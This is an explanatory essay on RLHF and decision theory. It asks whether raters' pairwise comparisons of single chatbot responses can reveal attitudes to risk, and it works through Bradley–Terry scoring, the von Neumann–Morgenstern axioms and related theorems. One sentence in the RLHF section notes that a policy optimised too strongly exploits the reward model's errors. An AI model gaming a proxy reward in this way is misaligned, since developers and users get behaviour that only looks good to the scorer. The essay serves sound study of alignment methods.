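# Can pairwise comparisons of single outcomes reveal human attitudes toward risk?

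## Outcomes, gambles and the comparison data used in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially language models, on people's judgements of what those systems produce. Usually, a person reads two responses to the same request and marks the better one, and developers then train the model to produce more of what people picked. Each judgement compares single responses, but a trained model draws its response at random from many possible ones, so the same question asked twice can get a good answer and then a bad one. People who rely on the model have reason to care about the mix of good and bad answers, such as whether a better typical answer is worth the risk of a rare dangerous one. There is an open dispute about whether judgements of single responses can reveal these preferences. It draws on decision theory, the study of how to choose when results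 are uncertain.

An *outcome* is one realised result that a rater can judge, such as a single response or a single trajectory (the complete record of what an agent did on one occasion). A *lottery*, or *gamble*, is a probability distribution over outcomes, and a *sure outcome* is one that a person receives with probability 1. A person's *attitude to risk* is the part of her ranking of lotteries that isn't determined by how she ranks the sure outcomes in them.

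### From labels to scores

Companies collect comparisons through many kinds of interface, several of which Lambert (2026) reproduces in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For an early version of Claude, Anthropic's researchers had raters chat with the model and compare each pair of answers on an eight-point scale, which ran from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other and did not allow ties. Before fitting the reward model, they reduced each rating to a single bit recording which answer had won, as is common practice. When raters rank more than two responses, developers often break the ranking into pairs, according to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). The winning answer may itself be wrong, only less so than the other. The resulting dataset is a list of triples, each containing a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a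 rejected response $y_r$. For InstructGPT, whose methods OpenAI later used for ChatGPT, the list covered about 33,000 prompts.

To get from wins and losses to numbers, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It starts from the assumption that each response has a hidden score $r$, and that the scores fix how probable each choice is:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

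The log-odds of choosing one response over another equal the difference between their scores. Two responses with equal scores are each chosen half the time, while a response that leads by 1 is chosen 73% of the time and one that leads by 3 is chosen 95% of the time. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, but doubling every score raises the 73% to 88%. The sizes of the gaps between scores therefore matter as well as their order, and the unit of the scores depends on how inconsistent the choices are.

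People sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again, and *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) starts from this inconsistency. It may not take the particular form that Bradley and Terry assumed. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) names two assumptions behind their formula, that choice depends only on score differences and that preferences are transitive, and reports that both fail in practice. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) also point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets typically hold one label per pair, so nobody observes how often raters would pick each response. The fitted model has to infer these frequencies from similar pairs.

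The fitted model is the *reward model*, usually a language model with an added layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. Its developers adjust it to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)\Big].$$

If the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point below the rejected one, the loss on that pair is about 1.31. If it scores the chosen response 1 point above, the loss is about 0.31. Training therefore raises the scores of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones, most strongly when the current scores disagree with the label.

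In the last stage the language model itself changes. Researchers call it a *policy*, written $\pi$, because they treat it as a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. They look for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

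The first term is the expected score. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the language model as it stood before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the policy's distribution differs from the reference model's, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the two closer together. Lambert explains the penalty as a guard against over-optimisation, because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want and a policy optimised too strongly for its scores ends up exploiting its errors. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model, but they infer the size of improvements from the same Bradley–Terry formula.

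### A policy is a lottery

For a fixed prompt, a policy is a lottery in the exact sense given above. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, and there are three possible responses, which raters rank from best to worst: a thorough and correct answer, a bland suggestion to ask a pharmacist, and a confident mistake. A careful policy always suggests asking a pharmacist. A bold policy gives the thorough answer 95% of the time and the mistake 5% of the time. If the reward model scores the three responses 3, 1 and −6, the bold policy has an expected score of $0.95\times 3-0.05\times 6=2.55$ and the careful one has 1, so training (leaving the penalty aside) favours the bold policy.

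The raters compared a thorough answer with a referral and a referral with a mistake, but nobody asked them whether a 5% chance of the mistake is an acceptable risk to take for the thorough answer. The answer to that question came from the averaging. The lotteries over these three responses can be drawn as a triangle, where each corner is a sure outcome and every other point is a mixture. The raters' labels compare only the corners, but a policy can lie anywhere in the triangle.

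Whitfill and Slocum build this distinction into their notation. They define one preference relation over whole language models and another over responses to a given prompt, and they treat a comparison of two responses as a comparison of two lotteries, each of which yields one response with certainty. They also sum the expected scores over all prompts, so a gain on a medical question can offset losses on questions about style. The reward model's scores alone determine such trade-offs, so it matters a good deal what kind of numbers they are.

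### Ordinal and cardinal utility

*Ordinal utilities* are numbers that represent only a ranking. If 3, 2 and 1 represent somebody's preferences among three responses, then so do 100, 2 and −7, or any other numbers in the same order. Averages of such numbers have no meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two gambles, each offering an even chance of two outcomes. The outcomes have ordinal utilities 2 and 4 in the first gamble and 0 and 5 in the second, so the first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 leaves the ranking of outcomes the same but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which is now the higher of the two.

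*Cardinal utility* consists of numbers whose differences can be compared, as with temperatures. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, but the step from 10°C to 20°C is half the step from 20°C to 40°C on either scale. Similarly, a cardinal utility $u$ is fixed up to the choice of zero and unit, so $u'=au+b$ works equally well for any positive $a$. Changing the zero and unit never reverses a comparison of averages, but taking a cube or logarithm of $u$ can, so an expected score is meaningful only if the numbers are cardinal.

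Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed using people's attitudes to gambles to assign numerical utilities to outcomes. For example, if someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, we can offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and vary the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the probability of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

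### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

This procedure assumes that people value a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a person's preferences must satisfy four axioms for this to be true. In the axioms, $L\succsim M$ means that the person finds lottery $L$ at least as good as lottery $M$, $L\sim M$ means that she is indifferent between them, and $pL+(1-p)N$ is the lottery that yields $L$ with probability $p$ and $N$ otherwise.

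- Completeness: for any two lotteries, $L\succsim M$ or $M\succsim L$.
- Transitivity: if $L\succsim M$ and $M\succsim N$, then $L\succsim N$.
- Continuity: if $L\succsim M\succsim N$, then there is a probability $p$ at which $pL+(1-p)N\sim M$.
- Independence: $L\succsim M$ if and only if $pL+(1-p)N\succsim pM+(1-p)N$, for every lottery $N$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.

The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility,

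$$L\succsim M\iff \sum_i p_i\,u(o_i)\;\ge\;\sum_i q_i\,u(o_i),$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that $L$ and $M$ give to outcome $o_i$. This $u$ is cardinal. It will be called *risky utility* here, to keep it apart from *riskless utility*, a scale of how strongly someone prefers one thing to another that a researcher measures without any lotteries.

Continuity implies that people would accept a small enough chance of death for ten dollars. Few people think they would, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note, which carries a small risk of death. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates independence with someone who prefers an apple to a banana. She must choose between two coins with the same bias. Both give her chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives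 her an apple and the other a banana. Independence implies that she picks the apple coin, whatever the bias. In some well-known experiments, many people make choices that violate independence, even though it seems harmless in this example.

The theorem derives utilities from a preference over lotteries. If the only evidence concerns sure outcomes, the continuity and independence axioms have nothing to apply to. Completeness and transitivity remain, and for a finite set of outcomes they guarantee only an ordinal utility. Decision analysts who want to measure someone's utility under risk therefore ask about gambles. In *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026), for instance, every question is a choice between two lotteries, each with a list of outcomes and probabilities. An RLHF rater instead compares two texts, each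 of which is a sure outcome.

The theorem is nevertheless the usual justification for RLHF. Lambert's textbook describes it as giving designers a licence, in theory, to construct reward functions. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert adds that essentially none of its conditions hold for raters, whose preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the screen frames the choice, and can be circular when the material is complex. These objections are serious, but they are separate from the gap between corners and interior, which would remain even if every rater's preferences were perfectly stable and obeyed all four axioms.

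Reinforcement learning in general relies on a similar justification. According to Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some numerical signal received over time. Bowling and colleagues examined what assumptions this requires. They take a goal to be a preference over distributions of *histories*, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and apply the four axioms to those distributions. This gives each history a utility, and the reward for a step can be defined as the change in utility that the step brings. That reward may depend on everything that happened before. They need a fifth axiom for the reward to depend only on the latest step. Under this axiom, adding the same step to the front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor for that step.

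On one definition of "strength of preference", a person prefers A to B by as much as she prefers C to D when she is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C. Under this definition, even the claim that one improvement is as large as another is a claim about her preferences between gambles.

### Risk aversion, with and without money

Risk aversion is easy to define for money. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, considers an even chance of winning or losing £5,000. The average gain is zero, so a risk-neutral person is indifferent to the bet and a risk-averse person declines it. Expected utility theorists represent the risk-averse person with a *concave* utility function, in which each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. Suppose she has £10,000 and her utility is the square root of her wealth. The bet would leave her with £5,000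 or £15,000, and the average of the two square roots is about 96.6, which is the utility of about £9,330. That sum is her *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount she finds as good as the gamble. She would pay up to about £670 to avoid the bet.

None of this carries over directly to texts. A utility function can be concave in pounds because pounds already have a numerical scale, but chatbot answers have no such scale, and a thorough answer and a confident mistake have no average. Risk aversion cannot be found in utility itself either because, as Stefánsson stresses, anyone who maximises expected utility is by definition neutral towards risks measured in units of utility.

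The indifference probability still makes sense, however. In the example of the patient with the two medicines, suppose Ann and Ben both rank the thorough answer above the referral and the referral above the mistake. Ann would give up a sure referral for a gamble between the thorough answer and the mistake only if the thorough answer had a probability of at least 99%, while Ben would do so at 60%. They agree about every pair of single responses, but Ann prefers the careful policy and Ben prefers the bold one, which gives the thorough answer with a probability of 95%. Ann is therefore more risk-averse than Ben. For longer lists of responses, one person is more risk-averse than another with the same ranking if her indifference probability is at least as high for every triple of a better, a middle and a worse response, and higher for some. Her risky utility is then a concave transformation of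 his. There can also be a certainty equivalent, which is a single response that Ann finds exactly as good as the lottery, but there is no guarantee that anyone could write it.

This definition is comparative. To call Ann risk-averse outright, we would need another scale to judge her gambles against, and riskless utility is the obvious candidate. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone like Ann is really cautious or merely thinks a confident mistake is far worse than Ben thinks it is.

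There are five answers to whether labels on single responses can settle how people like Ann and Ben would rank policies. The most pessimistic is that a ranking of sure outcomes carries no information about attitudes to risk. Similarly, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that even unlimited, noiseless comparisons can leave a trained model far worse than the best achievable one. Defenders of current practice can reply that real choices are noisy, and that the rate at which people pick the worse response shows how much better the other one is. Whitfill and Slocum also use sure outcomes, but they measure this difference by asking raters how much money they would pay to have one response in place of another. A fourth answer, for those who doubt that people maximise expected utility, is to ask raters about whole distributions of responses. The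 fifth is that no data will settle the matter, so designers must choose an attitude to risk themselves and write it into the training objective.

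## Why a ranking of single outcomes fits every attitude to risk

Suppose a chatbot has three possible responses to a question. A is a correct answer, B is an honest "I don't know" and C is a harmful error. A rater ranks A above B and B above C. Policy 1 always responds with B. Policy 2 responds with A 90% of the time and with C 10% of the time. The rater's ranking is consistent with preferring either policy.

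Suppose that she obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and put her risky utility $u$ on a scale with $u(C)=0$ and $u(A)=1$. Policy 2 then has an expected utility of $0.9\times 1+0.1\times 0=0.9$ and policy 1 has an expected utility of $u(B)$, so everything depends on whether $u(B)$ lies above or below 0.9. Two possible raters look like this:

| | Rater with $u(B)=0.5$ | Rater with $u(B)=0.95$ |
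|---|---|---|
| A or B? | A | A |
| B or C? | B | B |
| A or C? | A | A |
| Expected utility of policy 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Expected utility of policy 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Preferred policy | Policy 2 | Policy 1 |

The top three rows contain every possible question about single responses from this list, and the two raters give the same answer to each. Developers therefore couldn't tell the raters apart by repeating the questions, however many times, or by asking for the whole ranking at once.

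The missing number, $u(B)$, determines how many new correct answers are needed to justify each new error. Suppose a developer can make the chatbot answer more often, which turns some of its "I don't know"s into correct answers and others into harmful errors. Each new correct answer gains $1-u(B)$ and each new error loses $u(B)$, so the change is worthwhile only if it brings more than $u(B)/(1-u(B))$ correct answers per error. This threshold is one for the rater with $u(B)=0.5$ and nineteen for the rater with $u(B)=0.95$. The ranking is compatible with any positive threshold.

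### The general argument

Let $u$ be any utility that ranks a list of sure outcomes as the rater does, and let $f$ be any increasing function, so that $f(s)>f(t)$ whenever $s>t$. Then $f(u)$ and $u$ rank every pair of those outcomes the same way.

The two functions can still disagree about lotteries. Pick three outcomes, from best to worst $x$, $y$ and $z$, and measure how far up the scale from $z$ to $x$ the middle one lies:

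$$s=\frac{u(y)-u(z)}{u(x)-u(z)},\qquad t=\frac{f(u(y))-f(u(z))}{f(u(x))-f(u(z))}.$$

Someone with utility $u$ prefers a gamble between $x$ and $z$ to a sure $y$ when the probability of $x$ exceeds $s$. Someone with utility $f(u)$ prefers the gamble when that probability exceeds $t$. If $s$ and $t$ differ, the two people disagree about every gamble whose probability of $x$ lies between $s$ and $t$. To avoid all such disagreements, $s$ and $t$ must be equal for every three outcomes, which means that $f$ changes only the zero and unit of utility.

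Since $f$ can bend as sharply as we like, the ranking fits every attitude to risk. For $n$ outcomes without ties, we can set $u$ to 1 for the best and 0 for the worst, and the other $n-2$ values can be any numbers between 0 and 1 in the right order. Comparing more responses does not help. If we add a partly correct answer D between A and B, we learn that $u(D)$ lies between $u(A)$ and $u(B)$, but we then have two unknown numbers instead of one.

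*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) applies the same argument to an agent choosing between a certain middling state and an even chance of the best or worst state. Raters always pick the better of two states. Two sets of rewards for the best, middling and worst states fit these choices perfectly: 0.5, 0 and −1, or 1, 0 and −0.5. The gamble averages −0.25 under the first set and 0.25 under the second, while the middling state is worth 0 under both, so the best action changes. The paper also proves that ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can learn from comparisons almost as efficiently as from rewards, but this result assumes that raters' choices are noisy and that the learner knows the form of the noise.

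### What training does with the missing number

A reward model has to give B a score, so training picks one even though the ranking doesn't determine it. Suppose the raters are unanimous. The Bradley–Terry loss then keeps falling as the gaps between scores widen, so the scores need some other limit, such as a cap that keeps A at most 6 points above C. If the dataset contains as many A–B pairs as B–C pairs, the loss is smallest when B lies halfway between A and C. On the scale from 0 to 1, that is $u(B)=0.5$, whatever the raters think about gambles.

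If A–B pairs outnumber B–C pairs by ten to one, training gains more by separating A from B. The loss is smallest when B lies about 4.2 points below A and 1.8 above C, which makes $u(B)$ about 0.3. If B–C pairs outnumber A–B pairs by ten to one instead, $u(B)$ is about 0.7. A reckless policy that gives the correct answer 60% of the time and the harmful error 40% of the time has an expected utility of 0.6, so it beats policy 1 when $u(B)$ is 0.3 or 0.5 and loses when $u(B)$ is 0.7. The raters' preferences are the same in all three cases, so the developers' choice of which pairs to show, rather than the raters' attitude to risk, determines which policy wins.

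Real raters are rarely unanimous, and their disagreements also affect the scores. But their labels are nearly unanimous when one response is clearly better, as when an honest "I don't know" is compared with a harmful error.

### What a ranking does settle

A ranking is enough to settle some choices between policies. For example, a policy that gives A 95% of the time and C 5% of the time replaces half of policy 2's harmful errors with correct answers and changes nothing else. Everyone who ranks A above C therefore prefers it to policy 2, whatever their attitude to risk.

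The general notion is *first-order stochastic dominance*. One policy dominates another if, for every outcome on the list, it is at least as likely to produce something at least that good, and for some outcome it is more likely. To see why this is enough, number the outcomes $o_1,\dots,o_n$ from best to worst and rewrite the expected utility of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[u]=u(o_n)+\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\big(u(o_k)-u(o_{k+1})\big)\,P_\pi(o_k\text{ or better}).$$

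The ranking guarantees that every difference in the sum is positive. A dominating policy has probabilities at least as high in every term, so it has the higher expected utility for every $u$ that fits the ranking. Conversely, if each policy has the higher probability at some level, then for either policy there is a possible rater who prefers it, because her utility rises almost entirely at a level where that policy has the higher probability. A ranking therefore determines which of two policies is preferred exactly when one dominates the other.

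With A, B and C, a dominating policy must give A at least as often as its rival and C no more often. Policy 2 gives A more often than policy 1, but it also gives C more often, so neither dominates. Developers typically face this situation when they decide how readily a model should decline to answer.

If there are only two outcomes, such as a right and a wrong answer to a sum, dominance orders every pair of policies. The policy that is right more often is better, whatever the attitude to risk. Zhao and colleagues suggest bringing other tasks closer to this case by instructing raters to declare a tie unless one response is significantly better. They concede that this suits only a narrow set of problems, where a coarse notion of success is good enough. A chatbot that can be right, wrong or silent has three outcomes, so dominance no longer orders every pair of policies.

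### Risk aversion when people value different things

Economists found the same gap when they extended the theory of risk aversion from money to bundles of goods. Everyone ranks sure amounts of money the same way, because more is better, so Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt could define measures of risk aversion in the mid-1960s without mentioning rankings. With bundles of food, housing and leisure, people also disagree about how to rank the sure outcomes. According to Karni (1981), in *On the Correspondence Between Multivariate Risk Aversion and Risk Aversion with State-Dependent Preferences*, Richard Kihlstrom and Leonard Mirman observed in 1974 that we can compare two people's attitudes to such risks only if they rank the sure bundles identically.

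In the chatbot example, suppose Carl thinks that an honest "I don't know" is better than any answer a machine could give, so he ranks B above A and A above C. He chooses policy 1 over policy 2, as a very cautious person would. But he would also choose policy 1 over a policy that gives A for certain, so his choice is not evidence of caution.

The usual definition of "more risk-averse" compares only people who rank sure outcomes the same way. In the version used in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?* (Hayashi, 2020), Ann is more risk-averse than Ben if, whenever she finds a lottery at least as good as a sure outcome, he does too, and whenever she strictly prefers the lottery, so does he. A sure outcome is a special case of a lottery, so Ann and Ben must rank sure outcomes the same way. Hayashi therefore groups people by their ranking of sure outcomes and compares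 risk aversion only within a group.

Kihlstrom and Mirman's main result, as Karni (1988) summarises it in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis of Multivariate Risk Aversion*, is that ordering the people in such a class by the concavity of their risky utilities is equivalent to ordering them by their certainty equivalents. In the table, the rater who prefers policy 1 is the more risk-averse of the two, because raising the other rater's utilities to the power 0.074 gives that rater's utilities, and this transformation is concave. It leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and turns 0.5 into 0.95. Kihlstrom and Mirman held the ranking fixed so that the remaining differences between people would be differences in their attitude to risk. They could compare those attitudes only because the ranking does not determine them.

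Karni's 1988 paper extends the comparison to people who do not maximise expected utility. Such a person can have a different "local" utility function for each lottery she might hold, which describes how she would rank small changes to that lottery. Two people are comparable only if their local utility functions rank outcomes in the same way at every lottery, and these rankings need not match how either person ranks sure bundles. A ranking of sure outcomes is therefore even less informative when people do not maximise expected utility.

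Hayashi's own theorem concerns groups, which matters because companies pool labels from many raters. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if a group prefers one lottery to another whenever all its members do, and both the group and its members maximise expected utility, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Suppose a group of two people with equal weights compares an allocation that gives them 9 and 0 units of some good with one that gives them 4 each. If each person's utility equals the amount she receives, the sums are 9 and 8, and the group prefers the unequal allocation. If each person's utility is the square root of that amount, the sums are 3 and 4, and the group prefers the equal one. Each person's ranking of amounts is the same in both cases, with more above less.

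So individual rankings do not determine even how the group ranks *sure* outcomes. Hayashi proves that, under these assumptions, they are sufficient only if one member's preferences decide everything for any given set of rankings. The theorem is about people who care only about their own consumption, and raters of chatbot answers are not like that. But a weighted sum depends on the sizes of utilities in any setting, so pooling many raters' labels does not supply the information about those sizes that each rater's labels lack.

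### Trade-offs between prompts

A ranking would be enough for a developer if the model could always give the best response, since that policy dominates all others. Attitudes to risk matter because no such policy is available. The reasons vary, and researchers have proved different theorems about them.

Whitfill and Slocum call a model feasible if the network can represent it and it stays close enough to the pretrained model. They assume finitely many prompts and responses, and a single preference over models, which they take to be the developer's, that satisfies the four axioms. They prove (Theorem 4.1) that any algorithm that chooses a model from a dataset of comparisons, however large, will fail to return the most preferred feasible model for some feasible set and some preference that satisfies the axioms.

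We can prove this using Policies 1 and 2 as the only feasible models. Whitfill and Slocum give a different proof that doesn't involve attitudes to risk on a single prompt. They take two models that differ on two prompts, one better on the first and the other better on the second. They then take two preferences that agree about everything within each prompt but weight the prompts differently, so that one favours the first model and the other favours the second. Both preferences generate the same labels, so any algorithm returns the same model for both, which is wrong for one of them.

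In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error and a rival makes small improvements on two other prompts. The rival wins two of the three comparisons, but it is far worse if the correction is worth 100 and each improvement is worth 0.2.

The two preferences in the proof agree even about lotteries over responses to the same prompt. Somebody who knew the exact exchange rate between harmful errors and correct answers on every single prompt would still not know which model to choose. Another of the paper's theorems identifies what else she would need. Two sets of scores $r^{(1)}$ and $r^{(2)}$ represent the same preference over models if and only if

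$$r^{(1)}(x,y)=a\,r^{(2)}(x,y)+b(x)$$

for some positive number $a$ and some function $b$ of the prompt. Each prompt can have its own zero, but all prompts must share a unit. Raters who only ever compare two responses to the same prompt provide no ranking that connects the units of different prompts.

For a user, choosing a model is also a choice between gambles, because she does not know which questions she will need to ask next year. Each model gives her a lottery over pairs of prompts and responses. A model that writes with excellent style but occasionally gives dangerous medical advice is a different lottery from one that is dull and safe.

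To check whether such trade-offs arise in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a run of direct preference optimisation. The overall loss fell, but on 27% of the examples it ended higher than it started, so training improved some cases at the expense of others. The loss does not measure how much anyone cares about a prompt, so this result does not show whether people would have objected to these trade-offs.

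### How much a ranking can cost

Theorem 4.1 shows that an algorithm will sometimes fail to find the best model. The model it finds may be nearly as good, so Zhao and colleagues ask how much worse it can be. They treat a pretrained model as a fixed collection of strategies, and further training as learning which strategy to use for which question. There are far more questions than the model can distinguish, so it has to use the same strategy for many of them. Even a strategy that always behaves the same way is then a gamble, because the model cannot identify which of those questions it has been given.

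The following numbers fit a small example of theirs, with three equally common questions that the model cannot distinguish:

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Specialised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The cautious strategy is the best overall, although it is not the best on any single question. Earlier work showed that standard RLHF is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for each rival it beats on each ballot. If each question counts as a ballot, the direct strategy gets 4 points, the cautious one 3 and the specialised one 2, so RLHF picks the direct strategy.

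Replacing the Borda count with another rule that uses only rankings would not solve the problem. If the cautious strategy were worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 on the three questions, every ranking would stay the same, but the strategy's total would fall to 1.3 and the direct strategy would be the right choice. Any such rule would have to give the same result in both cases.

Their main theorem concerns the worst case. For any pretrained model with $m$ strategies, and any training algorithm that uses only comparisons, there is a utility function for which the best achievable model is better than the trained one by a factor of at least some constant times $\sqrt m$. This holds even if the algorithm can choose any comparisons, without limit, and the answers are free of noise. With a hundred times as many strategies, the guaranteed gap is ten times as large. The theorem shows only that such a utility function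 exists, and the gap may be much smaller for people's actual utilities.

Zhao and colleagues argue that reasoning is one area where they are not. Models that reason well often backtrack, returning to an earlier step to check or correct it. Backtracking is usually unnecessary but occasionally prevents a wrong answer, like the cautious strategy in the table. The team took 50 questions from two mathematics and reasoning benchmarks and picked two correct responses to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stood in for a human rater, preferred the response without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. The result was similar whether the model followed OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT raters or a simple request to pick the better response.

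Since both responses were always correct, the experiment covers only cases in which caution wasted time. A real dataset would also contain pairs in which backtracking rescued the answer, and raters would presumably reward it there. But each rescue would count as one win, the same as each slightly tidier proof. The experiment suggests that half of the table is realistic, but it cannot show what the total would be.

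The theory also implies that a little numerical information can greatly reduce the loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the loss within a constant factor, whatever the number of strategies, if it can query a number of utility values proportional to $\log^2 m$. These would have to be values of the utility whose average the developer wants to maximise, and a rater's mark out of ten is not guaranteed to be such a value.

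### Agents in a random environment

For agents that act over many steps, much of the risk comes from the environment. For example, a robot can choose the same route twice and arrive safely only once. Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023), in *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call an agent "risk-aligned" if it acts on its user's attitude to risk. They designed tests of this in gridworlds, simple simulated boards that an agent crosses square by square, and applied them to a well-known agent that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017. They attribute its shortcomings partly to the learning algorithm, which does not explicitly model risk, and partly to the form of the questions, which means the collected labels "may not contain risk information".

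In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out exactly what various kinds of data determine about a reward function. They assume that a true reward function exists and that the value of a trajectory is its *return*, the sum of the rewards for its steps, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Two reward functions are indistinguishable to a learner if they would generate the same data. The data suffice for a purpose, such as finding the best policy, if any two indistinguishable reward functions lead to the same result. The findings below are for unlimited data and leave aside steps that can never occur.

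| What people compare | What their answers determine |
|---|---|
| Whole trajectories, without noise | At most the returns up to zero and unit, and in some environments less |
| Fragments of trajectories, without noise | Depends on the environment: at best the rewards up to their unit, at worst only their order and which of them are positive, zero or negative |
| Whole trajectories, with Bradley–Terry noise | The returns up to their zero |
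| Fragments, with Bradley–Terry noise | The rewards themselves |
| Lotteries over whole trajectories | The returns up to zero and unit |

The bottom row is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applied to trajectories, and it is enough to rank policies by expected return. Noiseless comparisons of single trajectories can provide less information than this. In a deterministic environment they are still enough, because the agent can follow the highest-ranked trajectory. In a random environment the agent cannot choose its trajectory, so a ranking is not enough in general. Skalse and colleagues prove only a limit on what noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories can determine, and they leave the exact answer open.

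The row on fragments contains an apparent exception to everything above. In an environment with one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and $1+\gamma$, performing the first action twice has the same return, $1+\gamma$, as performing the second action once. A rater who is indifferent between these two fragments has fixed the ratio of the two rewards without considering any gambles. In the least favourable environment, by contrast, only one step ever earns a reward, and any positive number for that reward fits the data.

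The exception depends on what Skalse and colleagues assume about returns. The rater's indifference shows how the two rewards compare only if she values a fragment at the discounted sum of its steps. It shows which gambles she would accept only if she also values a lottery at its average return. Someone could add up rewards this way and still prefer a sure return of 4 to an even chance of 0 or 10. The returns would then be her riskless utility, and her risky utility would be a concave transformation of it that no comparison of fragments could detect.

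In both rows with noise, the comparisons should reveal more than in the corresponding rows without it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater makes mistakes more often when two trajectories are close in value, so the frequency of her mistakes indicates how close they are. Skalse and colleagues warn that these results "rely very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise" and that many other kinds of noise would not have this property.

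## Whether inconsistent choices reveal how much more one outcome is worth

This noise is the best defence of training on comparisons of single responses. If the frequency of raters' mistakes indicates how close two responses are in value, developers can estimate the missing number $u(B)$ from a large enough set of ordinary labels.

### From errors to a scale

The idea comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. When people judge which of two lights is brighter, they make more mistakes as the lights become more alike. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes this pattern as perhaps one of the most robust facts in psychology. It also holds for matters of taste, such as choices between colours. In 1927 Louis Thurstone turned the idea into a model of choice in which each option has a fixed value, but a person's impression of that value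 varies randomly from one occasion to the next. She picks whichever option seems better at the time. The closer two options are in value, the more often the less valuable one seems better.

Economists later worked out what pattern of choices would justify reading utilities off these frequencies. Write $P(a,b)$ for the probability that someone picks $a$ over $b$. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, look for a function $u$ such that, for any four options,

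$$P(a,b)\ge P(c,d)\iff u(a)-u(b)\ge u(c)-u(d).$$

The definition requires only that a bigger gap in utility always produces a more consistent choice, without specifying a formula for the noise. This implies the *quadruple condition*: if $a$ beats $b$ at least as often as $c$ beats $d$, then $a$ beats $c$ at least as often as $b$ beats $d$. In *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), Gérard Debreu proved that this condition guarantees that such a utility function exists and is cardinal, if the set of options has no gaps and the frequencies vary continuously.

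We can construct the scale without asking anyone about a gamble. Suppose we set the utility of C to 0 and the utility of A to 1, then search for a response M that loses to A exactly as often as it beats C. M must be halfway between A and C, so its utility is 0.5. A response halfway between M and A has a utility of 0.75, and we can continue until we have located B as precisely as we like.

In practice, nobody can write a response exactly halfway between two others, so developers instead assume a formula for the noise in people's choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two responses' scores equals the log-odds that people choose the first over the second.

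In the chatbot example, the outcomes are a correct answer (A), an honest "I don't know" (B) and a harmful error (C). If A beats B in 73% of comparisons and B beats C in 98%, the log-odds are $\log(0.73/0.27)\approx 0.99$ and $\log(0.98/0.02)\approx 3.89$, which puts A about 4.89 above C. If C has utility 0 and A has utility 1, B has utility $3.89/4.89\approx 0.80$. Policy 2, which gives A 90% of the time and C 10% of the time, has an expected utility of 0.9, so it beats policy 1, which always gives B. On this scale, a developer should accept a new harmful error only if it comes with about four new correct answers.

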